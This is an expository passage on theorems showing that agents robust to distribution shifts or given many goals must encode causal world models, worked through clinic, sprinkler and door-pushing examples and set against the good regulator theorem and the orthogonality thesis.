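# Theorems that robust agents must learn causal world models, and what they say about preferences

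## Agents, interventions and the question the theorems answer

A causal world model is information about how an environment works, detailed enough to predict what will happen when someone changes part of it. Since 2024, several theorems have linked such models to competence. They show that if an agent keeps doing well while its surroundings or its instructions change, someone who observes its behaviour in enough cases can infer how those surroundings work. Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, proved the first of these theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, for agents that cope with changes to their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*, for agents that can pursue many different goals. If every capable agent has to learn the same structure, people could predict something about agents not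 yet built, and perhaps something about what those agents would want.

Richens and Everitt define an agent as a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome and would act differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it changes its prices when demand shifts. A diagnostic program might be one too. The example of a small clinic is enough to introduce all the concepts the proofs need.

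### Seeing and doing in a small clinic

Richens and Everitt illustrate their problem with a medical assistant that learns to diagnose a disease from patient records. Many patients take painkillers when they feel ill. Suppose that one patient in five has the disease, and that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones take painkillers. Without painkillers, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a headache. Painkillers halve both headache rates.

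The clinic has three variables (disease, painkiller, headache), each with the value yes or no. Arrows run from cause to effect: from disease to painkiller, from disease to headache, and from painkiller to headache. The arrows must not form a loop. This graph, together with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, is a causal Bayesian network. The probability of any complete description of a patient is the product of the entries in the tables:

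P(disease, painkiller, headache) = P(disease) × P(painkiller | disease) × P(headache | disease, painkiller)

In the clinic's records, 28% of patients on painkillers have a headache, against 14% of the rest, so the pill looks harmful. Giving the pill to everybody would be an intervention, written do(painkiller = yes). It removes the arrow from disease to painkiller, because illness no longer affects who takes the pill. To predict the result, we delete the factor P(painkiller | disease) from the product and keep the other two. We find that 12% of patients would have a headache if everyone took the pill, and 24% if no one did. The pill therefore halves the rate of headaches, and the rate in the records is higher among patients who take it because most of them are ill. A network is causal when this deletion rule gives the right answer for every such intervention.

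The 2024 theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing the variable, adding a constant to it, and swapping yes and no. The theorem is restricted to these because a rule that depends on other variables can create a loop, and checking for loops requires knowing the graph, which the theorem is meant to recover. In this clinic, for example, the headache already depends on the pill, so the rule "give the pill to whoever has a headache" would make each depend on the other.

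Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this formalism, sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as how likely the disease is in a patient who takes painkillers. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something, such as giving everyone the pill. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently, such as whether this patient, who took the pill and feels fine, would have had a headache without it. Data from one level are rarely enough to answer questions at the next. Richens and Everitt cite a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing that observations alone are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

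### What a robust diagnosis requires

The assistant sees whether a patient takes painkillers and has a headache, and returns a diagnosis. Its policy is the rule that links what it sees to what it does. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. In the ordinary clinic, the best policy is to diagnose the disease in everyone who takes painkillers and in nobody else. This policy is right for 88% of patients, and taking headaches into account would not raise that figure.

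Then the clinic starts prescribing painkillers to all its patients. This is a distribution shift, because conditions now differ from those in which the assistant learned. In the 2024 theorem, a shift is a local intervention or a random mixture of several. Under the old policy, the assistant diagnoses the disease in everyone and is right 20% of the time. Under the best policy for the new conditions, it diagnoses the disease in patients with a headache and is right 84% of the time. Regret, written δ, is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and what the agent gets. Here it is 0.84 − 0.20 = 0.64.

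Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned to keep its regret low after such a shift without retraining. They assume the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out for itself what changed needs at least the same knowledge.

The old records cannot supply that knowledge, because a second clinic where the painkillers cause the disease could have tables that produce exactly the same records. The direction of the arrow is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the records do not determine it uniquely. In the second clinic, two thirds of the patients on painkillers have the disease, so prescribing the pill to everyone would make two thirds of all patients ill, and the best policy would be to diagnose everybody. The best diagnosis for a pill-taker without a headache thus depends on the direction of the arrow. If the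 assistant calls that patient healthy in the first clinic and ill in the second, an onlooker who knows its utility and knows that it performs well can infer the direction of the arrow from its diagnoses. The 2024 theorem extends this inference to whole networks and shows that low regret under enough interventions requires an approximately correct causal model.

In that statement, "model" means only information about the environment that one can recover from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their own theorem establishes that this information is there, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. A huge table of responses would count as a model if the responses were good enough.

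### Brooks against Pearl

Researchers had argued for decades about whether intelligence needs a model at all. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them from many activities running in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and acting, rather than from the usual separate modules that pass representations to one another. Richens and colleagues summarize his position as the idea that the world is its own best model, and they grant that later systems, which handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model, have largely supported him. Brooks later complained, in passages quoted in a history also called *Intelligence without Representation*, that critics often took him to oppose every kind of representation. The same passages suggest that he objected to assuming a robot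 must keep an objective inventory of the world and track each object individually.

Pearl held nearly the opposite view. Richens and Everitt cite him for the claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported that he expected causal reasoning to bring machines to human level, and even to give them free will and a capacity for evil. According to the blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, he regarded machine learning as "stuck on rung one", meaning it could find only correlations.

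Language models complicated this picture, since people write down what they know about causes. Pearl told Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, but that human-like AI needs other things besides causal reasoning. A February 2026 social media post, reproduced in New Savanna's *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), attributes to him the stronger claim that larger language models will never reach general intelligence, partly because they have access only to doctors' interpretations and not to a hospital's raw data on treatments. The two remarks are in some tension, because a doctor's interpretation is the kind of causal information found in books.

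In this dispute, the theorems support Pearl on one point, that robust performance requires causal knowledge, but they do not establish whether that knowledge comes from experiments or from reading. They are also consistent with Brooks's engineering, because a robot with no internal map could satisfy them if its behaviour across enough situations carried the information a map would have carried. They rule out an agent that stays competent under all those changes while its behaviour carries no such information.

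### The good regulator theorem

A much older paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), proves far less than its title claims, although people often quote it as if it had settled the question. Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem the corollary that a living brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming a model of its surroundings.

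Their set-up has a system whose state s varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action r, and an outcome z that s and r jointly determine. For a thermostat, s is the temperature outside, r the heating and z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

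To prove this, suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. One of the two outcomes is at least as probable overall as the other. If the regulator took the action that leads to it slightly more often, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random achieves nothing, and Conant and Ashby dismiss it as unnecessary complexity. Keeping only one action per state makes the regulator's action a function of the system's state, and that function is all they mean by a model.

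But a function can take the same value everywhere. Suppose the clinic has a sedative strong enough to put every patient to sleep. A regulator that sedates everyone always produces the same outcome, so the entropy is zero and nothing is random. The regulator therefore counts as "good", and so as a "model" of the patients, although nobody could learn from its actions who has the disease. Richens and colleagues object that a constant policy like this meets the theorem's conditions. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 explainer, makes the same objection.

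Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, had made a related complaint with a different example, a regulator that copies the state it sees. He also pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He wrote that if making a model means working out a system's structure from information about it, then the original paper's claim is "simply false".

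Commenters under Wentworth's post also disagreed about the word "good". One imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless somebody acts, and where action succeeds only some of the time. Doing nothing gives the most predictable result, so the regulator that does nothing counts as the best one. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had defined success as regularity and never promised desirable outcomes. That is a fair defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the title. Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definition of a model.

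Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem identifies what could force an agent to have a model. In his version, the regulator receives data about the system and stores a summary of it before learning which task it faces. For example, an assistant might read a patient's file, keep brief notes, and then hear whether the doctor wants a diagnosis, a prognosis or a safe dose. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different states of belief about the patient call for different responses in at least one task, the notes must preserve every difference between those states. If storage must also be kept to a minimum, so that the notes hold only what optimal performance requires, they contain exactly the probabilities that the file supports, in some encoding. A single task might not require this. The later theorems also rely on variety, with many interventions in the 2024 result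 and many goals in the 2025 one, and Richens and Everitt suggest reading their 2024 result as a more precise, causal good regulator theorem.

Many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that manages to regulate something as having a model. This keeps the old intuition that regulation requires a model, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation and need not be part of the agent's machinery.

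### Shared concepts and separate goals

An agent that must learn how the world works might still have any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

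The clinic shows why the thesis looks plausible. On the day everyone receives painkillers, about 14% of the patients without a headache are ill. If missing a case becomes ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose everybody, even though the causal tables haven't changed. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that a correct causal model of the environment's variables is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on those variables. Behaviour can be ambiguous for the same reason. An assistant that diagnoses everybody may give missed cases much more weight than false alarms, or it may have learned a causal model in which the pills cause the disease.

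The example raises two questions. The first is whether capable agents must share causal concepts. Two robust assistants in this clinic would have to agree about the arrows between disease, painkiller and headache, but the example supplied those three variables in advance, and another agent might describe the patients with different ones. The second is whether shared concepts would reveal anything about what the agents want. It seems they would not, since the same tables served two opposed policies. But they might if an agent's goals affect which parts of the world it has to model, or if, as some philosophers argue, moral facts are part of the structure it must learn.

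## The 2024 theorem: low regret under interventions requires a causal model

In the clinic example, an onlooker could infer the direction of one arrow from a single diagnosis. Richens and Everitt extend this inference to networks of any finite size, and to the probabilities as well as the arrows.

### The decision task

In the theorem, a causal influence diagram represents the agent's situation. This is a causal Bayesian network with two special variables: a decision D, which the agent chooses, and a utility U, which is a fixed function of its direct causes. The other variables make up the environment. In the clinic, D is the diagnosis, and the environment consists of disease, painkiller and headache. Arrows into D mark what the agent sees before it decides. The agent's policy takes the place of a probability table for D.

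Each environment variable has finitely many values, and the list of variables must include every common cause of any two variables on it. The agent need not observe every variable.

To mix local interventions, the clinic might toss a weighted coin for each patient, prescribe the pill on heads and change nothing on tails. Mixing interventions that fix every variable at once can produce any joint distribution over the environment's variables.

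Richens and Everitt represent an agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes a description of an intervention and returns the policy the agent would follow after it. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at that policy, so it applies to robust agents of any design. The oracle is δ-optimal if, after every intervention in the set, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best achievable. They rescale utility to run from 0 to 1, so a δ of 0.05 allows the agent to fall short of the best by up to 5% of the full range.

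The theorems rest on two assumptions. One is that the task is unmediated, meaning the decision does not affect any environment variable that affects the utility. Most prediction tasks qualify. Diagnosing a disease, for example, doesn't change whether the patient has it. Moving objects around with a robot does not qualify. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption mainly simplified their proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan later proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

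The other assumption, domain dependence, is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment variables. Without it, an agent could be perfectly robust and know nothing, like the regulator that sedates every patient. Domain dependence implies that for any decision there is some state of the environment in which another decision does better, a fact the proof uses repeatedly.

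### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about a perfect agent. For almost all diagrams that satisfy the two assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probability tables of the upstream variables, which are the direct and indirect causes of the utility. These include variables that affect the utility only because the agent sees them and responds.

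Theorem 2 shows that an observer can still recover an approximate model from the policies of an agent that makes mistakes, provided its regret never exceeds δ. Every probability in that model is within a margin γ(δ) of the true one. The margin is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effects are weak.

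Theorem 3 is the converse. Someone with a correct causal model of the environment can compute the best policy after any soft intervention. A soft intervention replaces a variable's whole table, possibly with one that depends on other variables, as long as this creates no loop. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, the regret is at most proportional to ε. The exact version was already well known, and Richens and Everitt added the approximate one.

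Together, the theorems show that an observer can compute an approximate causal model from a set of low-regret policies, and such policies from the model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that has some probability of curing certain diseases and of causing side effects. The doctor cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching what happens to the patients. To make good decisions across enough wards like this, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

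Local interventions are a narrow class, but policies that perform well under all mixtures of them contain enough information to derive good policies for soft interventions too.

### From a switch point to a probability

An example with two binary variables, where X causes Y, illustrates the main idea of the proof. The agent sees neither variable and makes a guess D about Y, with utility 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise. The probability that Y = 0 is 0.7 under do(X = 0) and 0.1 under do(X = 1). An observer knows the utility and the names of the variables, but not the graph or the probabilities, and can ask what the agent would do after any intervention. The numbers come from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), which prints the utility as "D AND Y", although its figures fit D = Y.

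If the observer asks about do(X = 0), a perfect agent guesses 0, which shows only that Y = 0 is more likely than not. To find the exact probability, the observer mixes do(X = 0) with an intervention whose result is certain. Let do(X = 0) happen with probability q, and do(Y = 1) otherwise. Then Y = 0 has probability 0.7q. As q falls from 1 to 0, the best guess switches from 0 to 1 at q = 5/7, where 0.7q = 1/2.

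The observer doesn't know the 0.7, but can find the 5/7 by asking about many different mixtures and noting where the guess changes. The rest is division:

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = (1/2) ÷ (5/7) = 0.7

Under do(X = 1) a perfect agent guesses 1, so here the observer mixes in do(Y = 0), which makes 0 the right guess. Y = 1 then has probability 0.9q in the mixture, and the guess changes at q = 5/9. Dividing again gives the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1), which is (1/2) ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. Since the two interventions on X lead to different probabilities for Y, X must be a cause of Y.

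Economists have long used the same device to infer people's utilities, by offering them lotteries with known probabilities and finding the point of indifference. Here the observer knows the utilities and infers the probabilities.

The general rule is hardly more complicated. Call the intervention of interest σ, and let σ′ be one that fixes every variable so that a different decision is best. Let a be the best decision under σ and b the best under σ′. Write A for the amount by which a beats b on average under σ, and B for the amount by which b beats a under σ′. The observer can read B off the utility function, because σ′ leaves nothing to chance. If σ happens with probability q and σ′ otherwise, the advantage of a over b is

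qA − (1 − q)B.

This is a straight line in q, so it crosses zero once, at the switch point q*. Therefore

A = B(1 − q*)/q*.

In the example, B = 1 and q* = 5/7, so A = 0.4, which is the difference between being right 70% and 30% of the time.

If the agent has more than two options, other options may be best for intermediate values of q. The observer then compares b with whichever option replaces it. Because expected utility is linear in q, a perfect agent never goes back to an option it has dropped as q rises. Richens and Everitt estimate the switch point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent still decides as it would under σ′.

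### Working backwards from the utility

Each switch point gives the observer an average advantage, which the observer uses to work towards a full set of probability tables. The observer starts with the direct causes of the utility, which appear in the utility function, then moves to their causes, and so on until no upstream variable is left.

The proof arranges matters so that each step has a single unknown. Suppose the observer wants the table for X and already has the tables for the variables on a path from X to the utility. An intervention fixes everything off that path. If X has more than two values, a local intervention also merges them into two, by leaving one value x′ alone and turning all the others into a single value x″. Let p be the probability of x′, and let β(x′) and β(x″) be the average advantage of a over b when X takes each value. The observer can calculate both from the tables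 already recovered. Then

A = pβ(x′) + (1 − p)β(x″), and so p = (A − β(x″)) / (β(x′) − β(x″)).

Suppose that X = 0 half the time. If nobody intervenes, Y = 0 with probability 0.4, and a perfect agent guesses 1. When the observer mixes "change nothing" with do(Y = 0), the guess changes at q = 5/6, which gives A = 0.2. The tables for Y show that guessing 1 rather than 0 has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when X = 0, and of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when X = 1. Hence

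p = (0.2 − 0.8) / (−0.4 − 0.8) = 0.5.

The agent never sees X, its utility depends on X only through Y, and it outputs only a guess about Y. We can still work out how often X = 0 from its guesses.

In a larger network, the observer repeats this step with the other variables fixed at different values. This fills in the rest of X's table and identifies X's direct causes, which are the variables that change X's probabilities while everything else stays fixed.

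The method has to be changed for variables that matter only because the agent sees them. The headache in the clinic is one, because the assistant's utility depends only on the disease and the diagnosis. Suppose the observer wants to know how often healthy patients without painkillers have headaches. With probability q, an intervention makes the patient healthy, withholds painkillers and lets the headache occur or not as usual. Otherwise, it makes the patient ill, withholds painkillers and causes a headache. A share 0.1q of all patients are then healthy with a headache, and a share 1 − q are ill with one. For someone with a headache, a perfect assistant changes its diagnosis when these shares are equal, at q = 10/11. The observer recovers the headache rate as (1 − q)/q = 0.1.

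### When the agent makes mistakes

Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05. In the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1), a wrong guess gives a regret of |1.4q − 1|, so the agent can guess wrongly only when q is between about 0.68 and 0.75. Depending on where in that range the guess changes, the observer infers a probability between 0.67 and 0.74, where the truth is 0.70. The same reasoning for do(X = 1) gives an estimate between 0.05 and 0.14, where the truth is 0.10. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be sure that X affects Y.

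If the two true probabilities had been 0.70 and 0.68, the ranges would have overlapped, and the observer could not have told whether X mattered. Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only where the margins of error cannot account for the difference, so their approximate graph has no false arrows but may miss weak ones. For small δ, the error in an estimated advantage A is at most about δ/q*, and errors of this size carry through to the later tables. In Richens and Everitt's simulations with two hidden variables, the procedure recovered the graph much better than chance even from agents with fairly high regret.

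The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that an imperfect agent switches between its guesses at a single point. An agent allowed some regret might switch back and forth, but this is harmless because every switch still falls within the permitted range. An agent that randomizes is slightly harder to handle, since it can sometimes guess wrongly outside that range too. The observer can then use the more frequent guess, but the range becomes about twice as wide.

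The proof has a more substantial gap when the agent sees part of the environment. The theorem limits the agent's average regret under each intervention, but the proof applies that limit after each individual observation. An agent could do badly after a rare observation and still have low average regret. For variables like the headache, where the proof relies on the agent's response to one observation, the proof needs this stricter limit as an extra assumption.

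### What the wrong graph costs

The example also shows what happens to an agent that has learned every correlation but has the arrow backwards. With X = 0 half the time, the original world produces the four combinations of X and Y with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

As with the second clinic, another world in which Y causes X can produce the same table. In that world, Y = 0 has probability 0.4, and X = 0 has probability 0.875 when Y = 0 and 0.25 when Y = 1.

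Under do(X = 0), the probability that Y = 0 rises to 0.7 in the original world. In the rival world it stays at 0.4, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. An agent that believes in the rival graph therefore guesses that Y = 1. If it is in the original world, it is right 30% of the time instead of a possible 70%, so its regret is 0.4. Under do(X = 1), the same agent has no regret, since 1 is the best guess in both worlds, so testing it only under that intervention would not reveal that its causal model is wrong.

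The opposite mistake leads to less regret. An agent that believes X causes Y, but is in the rival world, guesses 0 under do(X = 0) and loses 0.2. An agent that knows only the correlations could hedge by guessing 0 with probability 2/3, which gives a regret of about 0.13 in either world. No other policy can guarantee less in both. To do better reliably, an agent needs more information about whether X causes Y, such as from an experiment or a textbook.

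An agent could also have the correct model by luck. If it was built to assume that X causes Y, it would have zero regret in the original world without having learned the direction of the arrow. The theorem would still apply, because the agent's policies contain the correct model. "Learn" in the paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because the proof shows that the information is present but not how it got there.

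Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, on the limits of observation, generalises the story of the two worlds. Richens and Everitt give two reasons why it doesn't already imply the 2024 result. First, it is about answering every question about interventions, whereas an agent only has to make good decisions, which could have required much less knowledge. Second, it concerns what follows from observation alone, and many agents can experiment.

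The 2024 result is surprising because making good decisions under enough interventions requires the full causal model of the upstream variables. The agent's policies depend only on how expected utility responds to interventions, yet they determine the answer to every question about interventions on those variables. They do not determine counterfactuals. When X and Y were both 0, the tables in the example are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1/7 that Y would still have been 0 had X been 1.

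Transportability theory, a related field, studies when findings from one setting carry over to another, given partial knowledge of the causal graph. Its conditions are necessary and sufficient, but only for reasoners whose assumptions are all about the graph. Richens and Everitt point out that using it to show that agents need causal models would assume the conclusion. Neural networks have other biases, such as one towards smooth functions, and these might have been enough for good decisions in new settings. The 2024 theorem covers such systems too, because it doesn't restrict how the agent finds its policies.

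### How much robustness the theorem demands

The policy oracle receives a description of what has changed, which real agents seldom do. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem still applies to agents without this description, because not knowing the change only makes the task harder. An agent that keeps its regret low without the description could be given it and ignore it, and its regret would stay the same.

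The reply is sound, but it helps only where such agents can exist. The agent in the two-variable example observes nothing, so if nobody tells it about the intervention, it must respond the same way to do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1), and its regret is at least 1/2 under one of them. An agent that isn't told about an intervention can satisfy the theorem's condition only if it observes enough of what has changed. If it is told, it has to understand a description that uses variables somebody else chose.

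A bigger requirement is that regret stay low under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including variables the agent never observes. An observer who knows nothing about the graph of n binary variables has to examine each variable under every setting of the others. That makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, each with its own switch point, or 5,120 cases for ten variables and more than ten million for twenty. Many of these combinations will never occur in practice, and ordinary evidence of competence is little guide to how an agent would behave in them.

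Richens and Everitt list this among the limitations of their result. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned some of the causal model. The example slightly supports this, since an agent that handles only mixtures of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1) still reveals the 0.7, though nothing about do(X = 1). But they do not prove this in general. They also keep the requirement that regret be low in the worst case, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes for the later theorem about agents with many goals.

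The proof also requires the agent to be robust to masking, because at several points the observer hides some of the agent's usual inputs. Richens and Everitt count masking as a local intervention, but it doesn't seem to meet their own definition. A local intervention changes a variable's value for everything that depends on it, whereas masking changes only what reaches the agent. If the clinic hides the painkiller records from the assistant, the pills still work. Giving everyone the pill would also make the records uninformative, but it would change the headache rates.

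The modeller can often fix this by treating the entry in the patient's file as a separate variable that depends on the painkiller and affects only the assistant. Setting every entry to the same value is then a local intervention. But the agent must still perform well without its usual information, which the theorem's short statement does not make clear.

### "Almost all" environments

In Theorems 1 and 2, "almost all" means that an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Every probability and utility value in a diagram is a number between 0 and 1, so each possible environment is a point in a cube with many dimensions. The exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations and lie on surfaces with no volume in that cube.

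An exception can arise when β(x′) = β(x″). The formula for p then fails, because the value of X makes no difference to the comparison between the two decisions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes only the variance of a second variable, when expected utility depends only on the second variable's mean.

Their proof also appeals to faithfulness. A network is faithful if all the independences in its probabilities follow from the graph, so that none is a numerical coincidence. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, illustrate a failure of faithfulness with a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heating just enough to compensate. The window then has no overall effect on the temperature, although the graph contains two paths from the window to the temperature.

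Researchers already knew that such coincidences have zero volume in two standard families of networks. Boeken and colleagues prove that faithful networks are typical in a more general sense. An arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful network faithful, and a small enough change to a faithful network never makes it unfaithful.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers design thermostats so that influences cancel, and their choices are not random draws from a smooth distribution. Near-coincidences are also a problem, since they have nonzero volume, and with limited data a tiny dependence looks the same as none. Zhang and Spirtes therefore studied a stricter condition in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), which requires every dependence that the graph allows to exceed some threshold λ.

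Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) found in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that this condition often fails. They generated thousands of random networks with linear effects and Gaussian noise and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. Among networks of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, at least one dependence fell below the threshold in nearly all networks for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01, and about 70% for λ = 0.001.

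The figures do not transfer directly to the 2024 theorem. They apply to an investigator who can only observe and must check the correlation between each pair of variables given every possible subset of the others, which leaves many opportunities for influences to cancel. The observer in the theorem can intervene. If the observer holds the heating fixed and opens the window, the room gets colder because the two influences no longer cancel.

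Uhler and colleagues remark, about a network of three variables, that an investigator who knew the causal order in advance would only need to test each arrow separately. Fixing all the other variables by intervention has much the same effect. A network like those in the simulation has about ten arrows. If their strengths are drawn in the same way, the chance that at least one is weaker than λ is about 65% for λ = 0.1, 10% for λ = 0.01 and 1% for λ = 0.001. Near-failures are therefore a much smaller problem for the theorem than for methods that rely on observation, at least for single arrows.

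They are a bigger problem for remote causes. The observer can recover how often X takes each value only through X's effect on the utility, which weakens at every step between them. Suppose five arrows lead from X to Y through a chain of binary variables, none of which the agent sees, and each variable shifts the probability of the next by 0.3. X then shifts the probability of Y by 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. An agent that guesses Y could believe that X is always 0 when it is really always 1, and its regret would still never exceed 0.005. Theorem 2 still holds in this environment, since the error shrinks in proportion to δ once δ is small enough. But an agent with a regret of 0.01, which is excellent by most standards, could know nothing about how often X takes each value.

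## Later theorems for agents that act on the world, pursue many goals or see only part of it

The 2024 theorem covers only a single, unmediated decision, which excludes most of what people ordinarily call acting, such as watering a garden. Later theorems remove this restriction and several others, usually by adding a different assumption.

Like the 2024 proof, the later proofs make the agent compare an unknown probability with a known one. Richens and Everitt used the mixing probability q for this, while the later proofs use lotteries or long series of repeated tries.

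### Agents whose decisions change the environment

The 2025 theorem by Ceriscioli and Mohan covers mediated tasks, where a decision affects the utility partly through the environment. In one of their examples, an AI system controls a garden sprinkler. The system is given the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The utility rewards wet grass and penalises use of the sprinkler.

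This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what an observer could learn from this system. Suppose that rain always wets the grass. On a dry day, the grass gets wet 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. Wet grass has a utility of 1, and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2. The observer knows all this, but not that it rains on half the days in June.

To find out, the observer sets the month to June, leaves the weather alone with probability q, and makes it rain otherwise. The sprinkler then raises the chance of wet grass by 0.8 × 0.5 × q = 0.4q, which is worth the cost only if q is above 1/2. A perfect agent therefore changes its decision at q = 1/2. The observer can then calculate that the share of dry days is 0.2 / (0.8 × 1/2) = 0.5.

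The effect of the sprinkler itself is harder to recover. In another garden, the grass on dry days might get wet 100% of the time with the sprinkler on and 20% of the time with it off. The difference is 0.8 again, so a perfect agent would make the same decisions in both gardens under every local intervention.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a May 2025 workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, requires the observer to know a good deal about the decision beforehand. The observer must have the list of variables, the utility function, the direct causes and effects of the decision, any other direct causes of those effects, and the arrows among all of these. The observer also needs the probability tables for the variables that the decision directly affects. The algorithm recovers the remaining arrows and the tables of the other upstream variables,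 working backwards from the utility as in the 2024 proof. In the garden example, it would learn about the weather, but the observer would have to supply the sprinkler's effects, which are what mediation added to the problem.

The algorithm also requires the agent's policies to be optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote in an earlier version of the paper that they were still extending the work to agents with limited regret, and in the final abstract they mention only optimal policies.

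The workshop paper also requires that no decision be best for every value of the utility's other direct causes, which seems too strong. In unmediated tasks this condition is equivalent to domain dependence, but in mediated tasks it is stricter and appears to rule out the sprinkler example. If we hold the wetness of the grass fixed, turning the sprinkler on only wastes water, so "off" is always best. The same is true of any task where the utility is the value of an outcome minus a penalty for the action. Yet the calculation for June worked because the observer intervened on the rain and not on the grass, so a weaker condition would probably be enough.

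Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their method to groups of agents. An observer who has one agent's optimal policies can treat the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables, provided that each of those agents responds to what it sees. Once the observer has the causal model, they can compute the best policy for every agent in the group, so a single robust agent could supply the causal knowledge that all the others lack.

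### Many goals in one environment

A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the effects of an agent's own actions, which were hidden in the sprinkler controller example. The theorem applies to an agent that stays in one environment and receives many different goals.

The environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. These transition probabilities never change. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this theorem, a world model is an estimate of all the transition probabilities.

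The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes five steps in a fixed order and reporting counts as one, the goal has depth 5.

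In this theorem, δ is a relative failure rate. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot would complete the repair half the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must complete it at least 45% of the time.

Suppose a robot is pushing a stiff door that opens with probability P = 0.3 on each push, and an observer wants to infer P from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then push the door 25 times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can press a red button and then push 25 times, with the door opening more than k times. Somebody shuts the door after each try, and the robot has no time limit.

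The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. If k = 6, it should press red, because the chance of more than six openings is 66%. If k = 7, it should press green, because the chance of at most seven is 51%. The observer can estimate P without watching the robot push the door, by raising k one step at a time until the choice changes. It changes at 7, so the estimate is 7/25 = 0.28.

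A robot with δ = 0.1 may pick the less likely alternative only when its probability is at least 90% of the other's. That happens only at k = 7, where the probabilities are 49% and 51%. The change therefore comes at k = 7 or k = 8, which gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32, respectively.

For the general bound, let X be the number of openings in m tries, and let k* be the value at which the robot changes its choice. Just before the change it preferred "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*". So

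P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − P(X ≥ k*)), and hence P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

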